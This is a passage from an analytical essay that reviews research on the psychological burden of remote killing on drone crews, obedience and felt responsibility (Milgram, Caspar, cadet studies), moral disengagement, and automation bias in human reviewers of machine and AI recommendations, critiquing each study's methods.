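Both comparisons are imperfect. Estimates for returning troops vary widely with the method, and the paper also cites an analysis that found rates from 4% to 17%. At 4%, there would be no gap. Medical records include only people who sought help and received a diagnosis, so they miss anyone who avoids doctors. Conversely, some people who fit the pattern on a checklist would not be diagnosed after a clinical interview.

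A control group from the same bases would help, and an earlier survey had one. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) reports that in 2010, 5% of drone operators scored at least 50 on the checklist, compared with 2% of airmen in non-combat jobs at the same installation. When the Air Force repeated the survey two years later, 1.6% of operators scored that high. The Air Force had meanwhile placed psychologists with security clearances in drone units, which may have helped. But the first survey was on paper and the second online, and different people answered, so the rate may not have fallen.

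Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, followed 678,548 enlisted US Army soldiers from 2012 to 2014, of whom 2,856 had worked as drone operators. Doctors diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the operators and 6.87% of the others. After adjusting for age, time since combat and other differences, operators were 34% less likely to receive the diagnosis. But they were also 35% less likely to be screened, and those who were screened scored about as high as other soldiers. The lower diagnosis rate may therefore reflect better health or less screening. The result also may not apply to Reaper crews, because Army drones mostly do reconnaissance.

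Xue and colleagues write that PTSD is as common among drone operators as among certain combat troops, and sometimes more so. The American surveys don't support so broad a claim. Xue and colleagues also credit Nelson and colleagues with a rate of 8.2% within 24 months, which does not match the 3.26% in the Army paper. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) reports a much smaller questionnaire study of 41 Israeli drone operators, most of whom had watched battlefield scenes. Their average depression and anxiety scores were well below the levels that would suggest a disorder.

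Averages can hide a badly affected minority. Lee met crew members who had loved the job, one who described being "absolutely cold" during a strike, and one who still woke from dreams of a particular explosion, but most were somewhere in between.

### Killing, witnessing and exhaustion

In surveys, drone crews do not name killing as their main source of stress. The most troublesome stressors in the 2012 survey were too few staff, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours. An earlier Air Force survey included crews of the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that carries no weapons. According to the Air & Space Forces Association, 48% of Global Hawk sensor operators reported high stress, compared with 41% of those on the armed Predator and Reaper.

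The most common complaints among drone crews are a poor guide to what causes severe harm. If 1,000 operators all worked rotating shifts and 50 of them had taken part in a strike that killed a child, shift work would almost certainly be the most common complaint, even if those 50 accounted for half of the cases of severe harm.

In *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), Chappelle's group surveyed 715 operators who had seen at least one traumatic event in real time. About 6% met the symptom criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. The risk rose with the number of times they had watched enemy forces kill civilian bystanders or felt partly responsible for a bystander's injury or death. It made no difference whether anyone had foreseen the danger to bystanders. Working 51 hours or more a week also raised the risk.

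The link between felt responsibility and symptoms is striking, but either could contribute to the other. Feeling responsible for a death may lead to symptoms. Someone who already has nightmares about a strike may also come to feel more responsible for it, or remember more such strikes, and a single survey cannot separate these explanations.

Working hours are just as hard to interpret. In the 2014 paper, operators who worked at least 51 hours a week were about 2.4 times as likely to meet the criteria for PTSD as those who worked less, and the increase was similar for those with more than two years in the post. Tiredness might explain this, but more hours spent watching a war also mean more chances to see something terrible. Understaffing increases both tiredness and exposure, because fewer people must cover the same missions. Together, hours and time in the post explained only about 3% of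 the variation in who met the criteria.

In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) measured moral injury more directly. Roughly 370 active-duty drone personnel completed the Moral Injury Events Scale and reported how often they had experienced 16 kinds of combat event remotely and how much support they got from colleagues and leaders. Exposure to combat events was about twice as strongly related to moral injury as social support was. Events involving non-combatants, and events for which people felt responsible, mattered most. Support from leaders was linked mainly to a weaker sense of betrayal, as Shay might have expected.

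Some of the link between seeing non-combatants harmed and moral injury may come from overlap between the questions. The link was strongest for the part of the scale about witnessing wrongs, and people who have often seen civilians harmed will naturally report witnessing more wrongs. The evidence that support protects people from the effects of what they see is weaker still. With 128 combinations of event, support and outcome, about six would appear significant by chance. The researchers found two to three times that many, but some showed a more complicated pattern than simple protection.

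The effects of taking part in a killing are also hard to separate from those of watching one, since the same crews do both. Tanner Yackley, a former Reaper sensor operator, told the Special Operations Association of America that seeing the aftermath of a missile strike was difficult, but that what people on the ground did to each other stayed with him most. The sensor operator who watched the beheading had no decision to make. Some of the worst distress comes from events that the crew could not influence, which complicates any argument that treats distress as a sign of responsible decision-making.

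Stigma probably adds to the strain, though the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Other pilots have looked down on drone crews, who have received few medals and have often been compared to video gamers. None of Campo's interviewees thought the comparison was fair. Campo also found that crew members in squadrons that didn't usually socialize after missions were more than three times as likely to report a negative emotional reaction to their first strike. Spending time together may help people cope, or squadrons with good leaders and manageable schedules may simply socialize more.

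Staffing and shifts seem to account for much of crews' everyday exhaustion, while harm to bystanders is more closely tied to trauma symptoms and moral injury. There is weaker evidence that killing an intended target causes lasting harm by itself. More than a fifth of Campo's interviewees reported both positive and negative emotions about the same event.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Drone crews have good reasons not to admit to symptoms. Yackley said that taking a common type of antidepressant puts an operator on non-flying status. Crew members also worry about losing their security clearance, and much of what troubles them is classified, so they may not be able to describe it to a therapist without a clearance. About 4% of the aircrew in Campo's study had opted out of a strike to avoid killing, and half of them had tried to hide it from their leaders.

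Anonymous surveys reduce this problem but don't remove it. The 2014 survey reached operators through an email from their commanders, and about half did not take part. Those who didn't respond may have been the most distressed, or they may have felt fine and had little interest in the survey. Later surveys also miss people who left the service because of what they saw, which makes the remaining crews look healthier. Chappelle and colleagues did not ask which traumatic events their respondents had experienced, and a quarter had deployed to combat before joining a drone unit, so some symptoms may not have come from drone work.

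In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to study how far drone operators, sensor operators and the intelligence staff who support them suffer from PTSD, moral injury, depression, burnout and anxiety. The Special Operations Association of America describes the order but gives no results, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has reported any.

Remote killing can burden the people who do it, sometimes for years. Even a very good study of that burden would measure only how crews feel. To find out whether it also changes what they do, researchers would have to compare the decisions of burdened and unburdened crews in similar cases.

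## Whether a felt burden makes people hold back

Guilt can prevent a harmful act only if the person anticipates feeling it. An operator who expects to feel terrible after a strike may refuse to fire. Guilt felt afterwards may affect the next strike, either by making the operator more careful or by giving them a motive to believe that the victims deserved it.

Drone crews provide little evidence about whether a felt burden makes people hold back. The burden probably stops some people, such as the few in Campo's study who opted out of strikes. But if most of those strikes were lawful and necessary, these people were reluctant to strike in general rather than selective about which strikes to refuse. Experiments can provide better evidence because researchers can vary how heavily an act weighs on someone while keeping the harm the same.

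### Milgram's victims at different distances

In experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram studied volunteers he called teachers. An experimenter told them to give a man, called the learner, an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a word test, and to raise the voltage each time. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but Milgram hid this from the volunteers.

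*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) used Milgram's handwritten data sheets to compare 21 versions of his experiment, with 740 participants. Overall, 43.6% of participants went to the maximum 450 volts, but the rate varied widely between versions.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, no cries | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in the next room, cries audible | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
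| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Obedience fell as the victim came closer, from 65% when volunteers heard no cries to 30% when they had to hold his hand in place. Hearing his cries through a wall made almost no difference. Closeness still predicted obedience after Haslam and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the versions of the experiment.

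Closeness may have made the act weigh more on people, but it also gave them more reason to believe that the man was being hurt. Many volunteers seem to have doubted the set-up. The cries came from a tape recorder, and someone who suspects this may stop suspecting it when the man is sitting behind them. Closeness would then have convinced volunteers of the harm, rather than making them more willing to refuse. Haslam and colleagues did not measure what each volunteer believed, so they could not separate the two explanations.

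The experiments also can't show selective restraint in the full sense, because there was no version in which stopping would have been a mistake. But they can partly test for it by showing whether people responded to the amount of harm. In three versions, the learner mentioned heart trouble at the start. That should have made the shocks seem more dangerous, yet it had no detectable effect on obedience after adjustment. (The learner also complained about his heart in the standard script, so the early warning may have added little.) Bringing the learner into the room made the shocks no more dangerous, but it cut obedience by more than a third. A reviewer who responded like this would protect people shown on the screen better than people in equal danger who weren't shown.

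Seeing others refuse had a larger effect than touching the victim. When two fellow teachers, both actors, defied the experimenter, only 10% of volunteers went to the end. Nearly everyone carried on when they only had to read out the words while somebody else gave the shocks. When volunteers set the voltage themselves, only one person in 40 reached 450 volts. But nobody was telling those volunteers to go higher, and most people don't want to electrocute a stranger, so felt responsibility may not be what held them back.

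Milgram deliberately varied the circumstances, so his results are better evidence of cause than a survey would be. But he ran the versions one after another, with only 20 or 40 people in each, and recordings show that the experimenter often pressed people harder than the published script allowed. The fall from 65% to 30% is probably too large for these problems to explain fully.

### When holding back costs more lives

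Refusing was always right in Milgram's experiments, but *Trolley dilemma in the sky* (Christen, Narvaez and colleagues, 2021) tested a choice in which doing nothing would kill five people and acting would kill one. In the study, 172 civilian students and 75 US Air Force Academy cadets flew a simulated drone with a joystick. In the military version, a missile was already heading for five suspected terrorists when a message revealed that they were friendly soldiers. Participants had ten seconds to divert it to another spot, where it would kill one person. The firefighting version had the same structure, but the drone fired water at a forest fire and five firefighters appeared in the way. A control group only chose between photographing five people in a national park and photographing one.

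The person at the other spot was first a peer, then a commander, then a member of the participant's family. Most people diverted the missile towards the peer, but fewer diverted it as the victim became more important to them. Those who still diverted it took longer to press the button, which Christen and colleagues interpret as a sign of emotional conflict.

The setting also mattered for civilians, who were much more willing to sacrifice the family member when fighting fires than when fighting a war. Cadets' responses did not differ significantly between the military and firefighting versions of any of the three missions.

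Here a heavier burden made people hold back from killing, but each person who held back let five people die instead of one. Some would defend that choice when the one is their own mother or brother. But as a safeguard, this burden offers little protection to people the operator has never met, and a real crew watches almost no one else. People who mostly declined to divert tended to explain their choice by who the victim was, while those who mostly diverted talked about the greater good.

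Christen and colleagues assigned people to the military, firefighting or control version at random, so differences between those groups are good evidence that the version caused them. The effect of the victim's identity is less certain, because everyone met the three victims in the same order. Civilians in the control group made similar choices throughout, which suggests that repetition alone didn't change their choices. But cadets in the control group switched less often in later rounds, so repetition may account for part of the fall among cadets. The study also counted anyone who froze for ten seconds as having decided not to divert. Participants had neither picked the original target nor fired the missile, so the simulation left out the decision that weighs most on real crews.

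### Marshall's claim about soldiers who did not fire

If people had a strong resistance to killing, we might expect to see it in battle, and the American military writer S. L. A. Marshall said he had. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that only 15 to 20% of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in combat, even when the enemy was trying to kill them. He blamed an "inner and usually unrealized resistance toward killing a fellow man". The claim became famous and influenced how the US Army trained its infantry.

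Marshall's data are very weak. He said he gathered them in group interviews with soldiers soon after combat. Engen (2011) notes in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* that Marshall claimed to have interviewed more than 600 companies, which would have taken him until well past the end of the war. The Army historian Roger Spiller, quoted by History News Network, concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention". Spiller also reported that John Westover, Marshall's wartime aide, could not remember Marshall asking soldiers whether they had fired.

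In a letter in American Heritage, the writer, apparently Westover, insisted that he and Marshall had often discussed how many soldiers fired. He agreed that many American soldiers were not aggressive, but said the statistics were Marshall's own.

*S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (Chambers, 2003) draws on an interview with Frank Brennan, a former lieutenant who had escorted Marshall in Korea in 1953. Brennan was impressed by how well Marshall drew out the soldiers' stories. But Marshall took only a few cryptic notes, and who had fired came up only incidentally. Such notes could not have supported a percentage, and Chambers concludes that the wartime figure was probably a guess.

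Canadian records from the same war suggest otherwise. Infantry officers filled in questionnaires within weeks of leaving combat. *Against A Noble Lie* (2021), Book and Sword's review of Engen's book on the subject, reports that no officer complained of too little fire in the 161 forms Engen read. The officers were more worried about soldiers firing too much. They may have missed some men who didn't fire, and Engen also found complaints about soldiers not firing in American reports independent of Marshall. So some soldiers probably did hold their fire.

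Soldiers may have held their fire because they were frightened or exhausted, or had no visible target. Canadian riflemen were trained to wait until they could shoot accurately, because early fire wasted ammunition and gave away their position. Marshall also usually saw each company after a single fight, so even accurate figures could not have shown whether the same men held back every time.

Even if Marshall was right about everything, his soldiers' reluctance to shoot was general, since it extended to enemies who were shooting at them, and those are about as legitimate as targets get in war. The same reluctance might also have saved some prisoners and villagers, but Marshall's figures don't show whether it did.

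### How orders change the feeling of responsibility

Most people who carry out grave decisions have orders or procedures to follow. Milgram came to believe that people who obey enter an "agentic state", in which they hand responsibility to the person giving the orders. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* calls this explanation increasingly unconvincing. But decent evidence supports the narrower claim that orders make people feel less responsible.

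In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) had pairs of volunteers take turns as "agent" and "victim". The agent could press a key to take money from the victim or, in other groups, to give the victim a real and painful shock. Either act earned the agent extra money. Agents chose freely in one condition, while in the other an experimenter stood beside them and told them what to do before each press. A tone sounded a fraction of a second after each key press, and agents estimated the delay.

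The perceived delay indirectly measured the sense of agency, the experience of causing an outcome by one's own action. People tend to perceive less time between a voluntary action and its result than between an involuntary movement and its result. In the first experiment, agents judged the delay to be 370 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 437 milliseconds when they followed orders. In a second experiment, with about 20 people, agents also rated their responsibility directly, at 87% when they chose freely and 35% when they followed orders.

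Each person experienced both conditions, so the orders very likely caused the difference. But people's sense of agency was weaker whether they were ordered to harm the victim or to leave them alone. Orders seem to have weakened the experience of acting in general, rather than awareness of the harm specifically.

It is unclear whether this makes people do more harm, because adults in such experiments almost always obey, which leaves few refusals to explain. The free choices also suggest that we should not expect too much from felt responsibility. In the second experiment, agents who rated themselves 87% responsible still chose to shock the other person in about 19 of 60 trials, for a little money. In the first, people who had received many shocks as victims gave more when their turn came, even though they knew how the shocks felt.

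*Only giving orders?*, a later study from Caspar's group, found that people who gave the orders also had a weaker sense of agency. If that holds outside the laboratory, a chain of command could leave nobody with a strong sense of having caused the outcome.

### Cadets, privates and officers

Military life might strengthen this effect or teach people to resist it. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, compared 38 junior officer cadets with 39 civilian students. The civilians lost some sense of agency when they received orders. The cadets did not, but only because their sense of agency was already low when they chose freely.

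A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. Senior cadets, much like civilians, had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders, while junior cadets and privates showed no such difference. Training officers to answer for their decisions may have restored this difference. The researchers also found that junior cadets who stayed at the academy had a weaker sense of agency than those who left, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the senior cadets' result came from cadets with little sense of agency dropping out.

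Even so, the study compared different people at one point in time rather than following the same cadets over time, and the direct difference between junior and senior cadets when choosing freely was not statistically significant. It also measured how people experienced their actions, not whether they would refuse a bad order.

Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, did measure refusals. In a brain scanner, 53 Belgian officer cadets and 56 civilians heard orders to shock or not to shock a person whose hand they could see on a screen. Each of two sessions contained 80 orders to shock and 40 not to, and participants earned five cents for every shock they gave. The victim was working with the researchers and felt no pain, though the shocks made the hand twitch. Because people in pilot studies had never disobeyed, the experimenter told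 all participants that they could disobey.

The cadets refused less often than the civilians. In one session, 62% of cadets and 75% of civilians refused to give shocks in at least a tenth of trials; in the other, 66% and 71% did. But cadets also obeyed the harmless orders more reliably. Five civilians repeatedly gave shocks after being told not to, and no cadet did. Cadets also had to give the money to charity, which may have made shocking someone for five cents seem slightly less selfish and so complicated the comparison.

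Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing selective restraint, because participants could refuse both harmful and harmless orders. Six cadets refused more than 90% of the orders to shock, and no cadet regularly disobeyed the harmless orders, so these six were highly selective. But participants knew from the order which actions were harmful and only had to be willing to refuse, while a reviewer approving automated recommendations usually also has to work out which ones are harmful.

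The more often cadets refused, the worse they said they felt when they did give a shock (correlations of 0.47 and 0.59 in the two sessions) and the sorrier they said they felt for the victim (0.54 and 0.65). Refusal was more weakly correlated with felt responsibility, at about 0.3. Since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation, many cadets who felt responsible must still have obeyed.

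These are correlations, and the cadets rated their feelings after the task, so someone who had refused repeatedly might report feeling very bad to explain the refusals. But the repeated trials also allow guilt to work in both directions described at the start. A cadet who shocked the victim, saw the hand twitch and felt awful could refuse the next order because of it. This seems plausible, though the study doesn't establish that it happened.

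Caspar's group suggested in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* that people who keep their sense of agency under orders may be protected against wrongful obedience, but disobedience was again too rare to test this well. The 2025 experiment provides modest support, as cadets with a stronger sense of agency refused more shocks. However, the evidence was inconclusive when the same measure was scored another way.

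### Anger and mistreatment in Iraq

A burden can also build up until it makes someone more dangerous. In 2006 the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. It was the first of these surveys to cover battlefield ethics. About one in ten reported unnecessarily hitting or kicking a non-combatant or damaging Iraqi property. Soldiers who had high levels of anger, had heavy combat experience or had screened positive for a mental-health problem were nearly twice as likely as others to report this.

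The Army's acting surgeon general, Major General Pollock, gave a more favorable account in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. She said that anger was a normal reaction to seeing friends die, and that the troops who had such thoughts "did not act on them". The troops' own answers contradict her, and the true rate of mistreatment was probably higher than they reported, since people may hide such things even in an anonymous survey.

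Mental-health problems and mistreatment are linked, but that doesn't show that the problems caused the mistreatment. Heavy combat could produce both, or a soldier who had beaten a prisoner might have developed symptoms as a result.

Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) tested part of this in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, surveying 421 soldiers from a brigade in Iraq about misconduct, combat and symptoms. The frequency and intensity of combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, and after adjusting for it, PTSD was no longer a significant predictor. This removes much of the case that PTSD makes soldiers more prone to misconduct. The effect of anger remains unclear, and PTSD is a poor measure of guilt, as the evidence from drone crews also suggests.

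The same researchers mainly wanted to know whether training could reduce misconduct. Between December 2007 and January 2008, unit leaders led their own soldiers in 60 to 90 minutes of discussion, using clips from war films such as *Platoon*. In a survey of the brigade beforehand, 13.6% of soldiers said they had damaged private property unnecessarily. Afterwards, 5.0% of a separate sample said so, and the share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%.

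The brigade had no untrained comparison group, and the surveys covered different months of the deployment, so a change in the fighting may explain some of the improvement. Soldiers may also have learned which answers their leaders wanted. Still, the training taught soldiers what counted as wrong and that their commanders cared about it, which is a more direct way to encourage selective restraint than relying on distress to make them careful. To confirm that the restraint was selective, the researchers would also have needed to check whether soldiers became slower to act against real threats.

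### Killing again to justify having killed

Guilt after causing harm may even encourage further harm. In *Killing Begets Killing* (2007), Andy Martens, Spee Kosloff and colleagues asked students to drop small bugs into a machine that looked like a grinder but was rigged so that no bugs died. They assigned some students more bugs than others in a practice round, then let everyone drop in bugs at their own pace for a fixed time. Among students who saw some similarity between themselves and bugs, those assigned more in practice went on to drop in more.

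This is the opposite of what we would expect from ordinary guilt, which should have given these students the most reason to stop. Martens and colleagues suggest that people sometimes repeat an act partly to convince themselves that it was acceptable the first time, since stopping would mean admitting that something was wrong with it.

The researchers controlled how many bugs each student killed at first, which supports a causal reading. But they did not control how similar students felt to bugs, so that part of the result is a correlation. Later experiments by Martens and collaborators found a similar pattern and tried to rule out the possibility that students had simply become better at using the machine. Results from independent laboratories would be more convincing. Bugs are also very different from people, and no student had to choose between bugs it was right to kill and bugs it was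 wrong to kill.

### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura proposed a broader account of how people avoid guilt. In his view, people usually behave decently because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't. Moral disengagement refers to the ways of thinking that prevent this self-condemnation without changing people's moral standards. People can justify an act by a higher purpose, give it a harmless name, or compare it with something worse. They can pass responsibility to a superior or spread it across a group. They can also play down the damage, regard the victims as less than human, or blame them for what happened.

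People who carry out executions can use nearly all of these excuses. A guard who straps down one leg can think that the court made the decision, that the team did the killing and that the prisoner brought it on himself. The blank round in a firing squad works similarly, except that the excuse is built into the procedure.

In *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005), Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo compared three groups of staff at American maximum-security prisons. Members of execution teams were the most likely to justify the death penalty on moral, social and economic grounds, to disclaim personal responsibility and to dehumanize the condemned. Support staff, who comforted prisoners and the families involved, rejected such thinking most strongly. Guards who took no part in executions were in between.

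The pattern fits Bandura's theory, but it may not mean that carrying out executions changes how people think. People who already support the death penalty may volunteer for the team, and those who find the work unbearable may leave. Someone can also support the death penalty after careful thought, without having silenced their conscience. The study did not measure whether anyone refused to take part in an execution, or whether refusals depended on the strength of the case against the prisoner.

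If moral disengagement does protect people from guilt, the people who feel harm most keenly may need it most. Caspar and colleagues found a hint of this in the 2016 experiments, where people who scored higher on empathy showed a larger drop in their sense of agency when their action harmed the victim. The analysis was exploratory and the sample was small, but if the result holds, an employer who chose especially sensitive reviewers might get people with a stronger need to distance themselves from what they approve.

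The cadets who felt worst about giving shocks in the 2025 experiment refused the most. Refusing was an easy way to stop feeling bad, because the experimenter had told them they could say no and it cost them only a few cents for charity. Someone who would risk their career by refusing also wants the distress to end, but may find it easier to decide that the victim deserved the harm.

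## Automation bias: following the machine when it is wrong

A reviewer who must identify harmful automated recommendations can make two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on wrong advice, for example by firing at a friendly aircraft that the system has labelled a missile. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked.

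Neither mistake is automation bias unless other available evidence showed that the system was wrong. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it more loosely as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. But we can't say how much reliance is too much without knowing how accurate the system is and what else the person could have checked.

### Students in a flight simulator

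A 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick controlled both. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right, so a student could catch any of the aid's errors by checking them.

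Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

The participants were students earning course credit, and nobody's life was at risk. On average, they thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so people can apparently stop checking a system even when they underrate it.

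### Attention, trust, anchoring and lost skill

In an influential 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed much of this to attention. Both experts and novices tend to neglect an automated task when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick constantly did in the simulator. But if the aid had simply freed students to concentrate on the joystick, they should have kept the symbol on target better than the unaided students. They did not do significantly better, so perhaps some of them just relaxed.

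People also follow a machine when it is wrong because they have learned to trust it from its past accuracy, and that trust is often sensible. If a check takes 30 seconds and one recommendation in 50 is wrong, a reviewer spends 25 minutes on checks for each error found, and someone with a long queue may stop checking. In the simulator, students who believed more strongly that the aid made them accurate followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59). Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (−0.44), but this may be because students who caught the aid's errors knew about more of them.

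Organizations can make such trust routine. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and identification of aircraft, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

Anchoring means that people's judgment shifts towards the first answer they see. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" before opening the scan will probably look for signs of pneumonia first. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Some designs therefore ask for the reviewer's judgment first.

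Automation also weakens oversight more slowly, by eroding people's skills. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people to handle the rest. But people whose main job is to watch a machine get out of practice and lose track of what it is doing. As the machine takes on more of the work, its operator becomes less prepared for the emergencies it can't handle.

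Mitchell and colleagues apply the same argument to AI agents. They cite experienced programmers who take an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts could come from lost skill, but a skilled programmer in a hurry might take them too.

Medicine may face a similar problem. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses software that classifies bone marrow cells to help diagnose a blood cancer. Hospitals want it because specialists are scarce and short of time. If the software takes over routine cells, specialists will see fewer of them and may become worse at recognizing when it is wrong. This is plausible, but Gitau argues for it without measuring anyone's skill.

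### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people are vulnerable to automation bias even after they have made up their minds, which anchoring alone would not explain. In the first of two experiments, 135 university students on a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial pictures, one after another, for about two-thirds of a second each. Each picture was marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the students said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

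A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, then gave its own opinion. Students could change their identification before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told students that it could process such images but could make mistakes. It did not actually process them, and it disagreed with the student in half of the 12 rounds, whether or not the student was right.

When the robot disagreed, students reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases. Their first answers had been right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement only 53.8% of their final answers were right. In 61.9% of these cases, they also reversed the decision about firing that their first answer implied. The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference.

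The second experiment repeated the task online with 423 American adults. They reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is below chance. Random disagreement lowers accuracy this much because, when most initial answers are right, most of the answers it contradicts are right too. The robot's appearance mattered little. People reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box.

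The researchers had shown all of these people pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, and had asked them to treat the task as seriously as possible. The participants had also committed themselves to an answer before the robot gave its own. These two measures might have protected them, but most still gave way to the robot. Because every group had both measures, the experiments can't show whether either one lowered the reversal rate, or by how much.

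People who had first identified civilians reversed their answer less often than people who had first identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. That reluctance might protect some civilians from a faulty system, but it is not selective, because it would also spare enemies, which in this scenario would lead to civilian deaths. Participants did show some selectivity in that they reversed less often when their first answer had been right.

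Were the participants being unreasonable? They rated their initial confidence at only about 55 out of 100 and never learned whether an answer had been correct. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They did have one clue that something was wrong. If two judges answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies p and q, and their errors are independent, then

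P(agree) − P(disagree) = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

The person and the robot will agree and disagree equally often only if one factor in this product is zero, meaning at least one of them is guessing. Someone who noticed that the robot disagreed half the time could have inferred that one of them was probably guessing, but not which one. Many seem to have concluded that they were the one guessing. Twelve rounds are also too few to be sure of the pattern.

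The simulator study is cleaner evidence of automation bias because students could have looked at a reliable gauge, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a briefly shown picture. But the behaviour of Holbrook's participants shows that automation bias can make reviewers give up their own answers as well as miss errors. They had disagreed with the machine, often correctly, and then abandoned their answers. The task did not resemble real military identification, and trained crews might be less likely to change their answers.

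### Advice from people and machines

Human advisers can be just as persuasive. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets do command-and-control exercises for three months with an adviser, which was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. Afterwards the cadets considered an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. The options ranged from the deaths of all 6 million soldiers and no civilians to the deaths of all 4 million civilians and no soldiers.

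After making a first choice, each cadet received a written recommendation from the adviser to minimize total deaths. Thirty of the 62 cadets shifted their answer (20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one). The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more people died overall, and 28 of those 30 shifted again. By the end, about a third of the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one was less protective.

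The dilemma had no correct answer, so these shifts were not errors. Some cadets might have changed their answers simply because they were asked again, and the study had no group without advice for comparison. The groups were small enough that the true rates for robot and human advisers could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction. Still, the results give no sign that the robot swayed cadets more than a human adviser did. Some cadets said they distrusted it on moral questions, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others moved towards its recommendation because they found the argument about fewer deaths convincing.

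Horowitz and Kahn also compared human and AI advice, in a much larger experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion, which could be right or wrong, and were allowed to change their answer. They changed it more often for a human analyst than for an AI system when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in training.

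Some of what looks like automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice, especially from someone or something that seems competent. That willingness can still do harm, and a faulty program can mislead more people than a human adviser with poor judgment because it can give the same wrong advice in a thousand offices instead of one.

### Does experience help?

Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how familiarity with AI affects reliance on it. They scored people on what they knew about AI, how much they had heard about it and whether they had used it or written code. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while more knowledge makes them aware of its limits.

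These rates include both people who accepted a good correction and people who abandoned a right answer, so they are not error rates. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that the most experienced people resisted bad advice, or that they also ignored good advice.

In another analysis, Horowitz and Kahn separately counted switches from wrong to right on good advice and from right to wrong on bad advice. Among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This suggests that experience made them more selective about when to follow the system. But the researchers couldn't assign people a background in AI, so education or general ability may explain part of the difference. The results near the top of the scale are also less certain because few people scored there.

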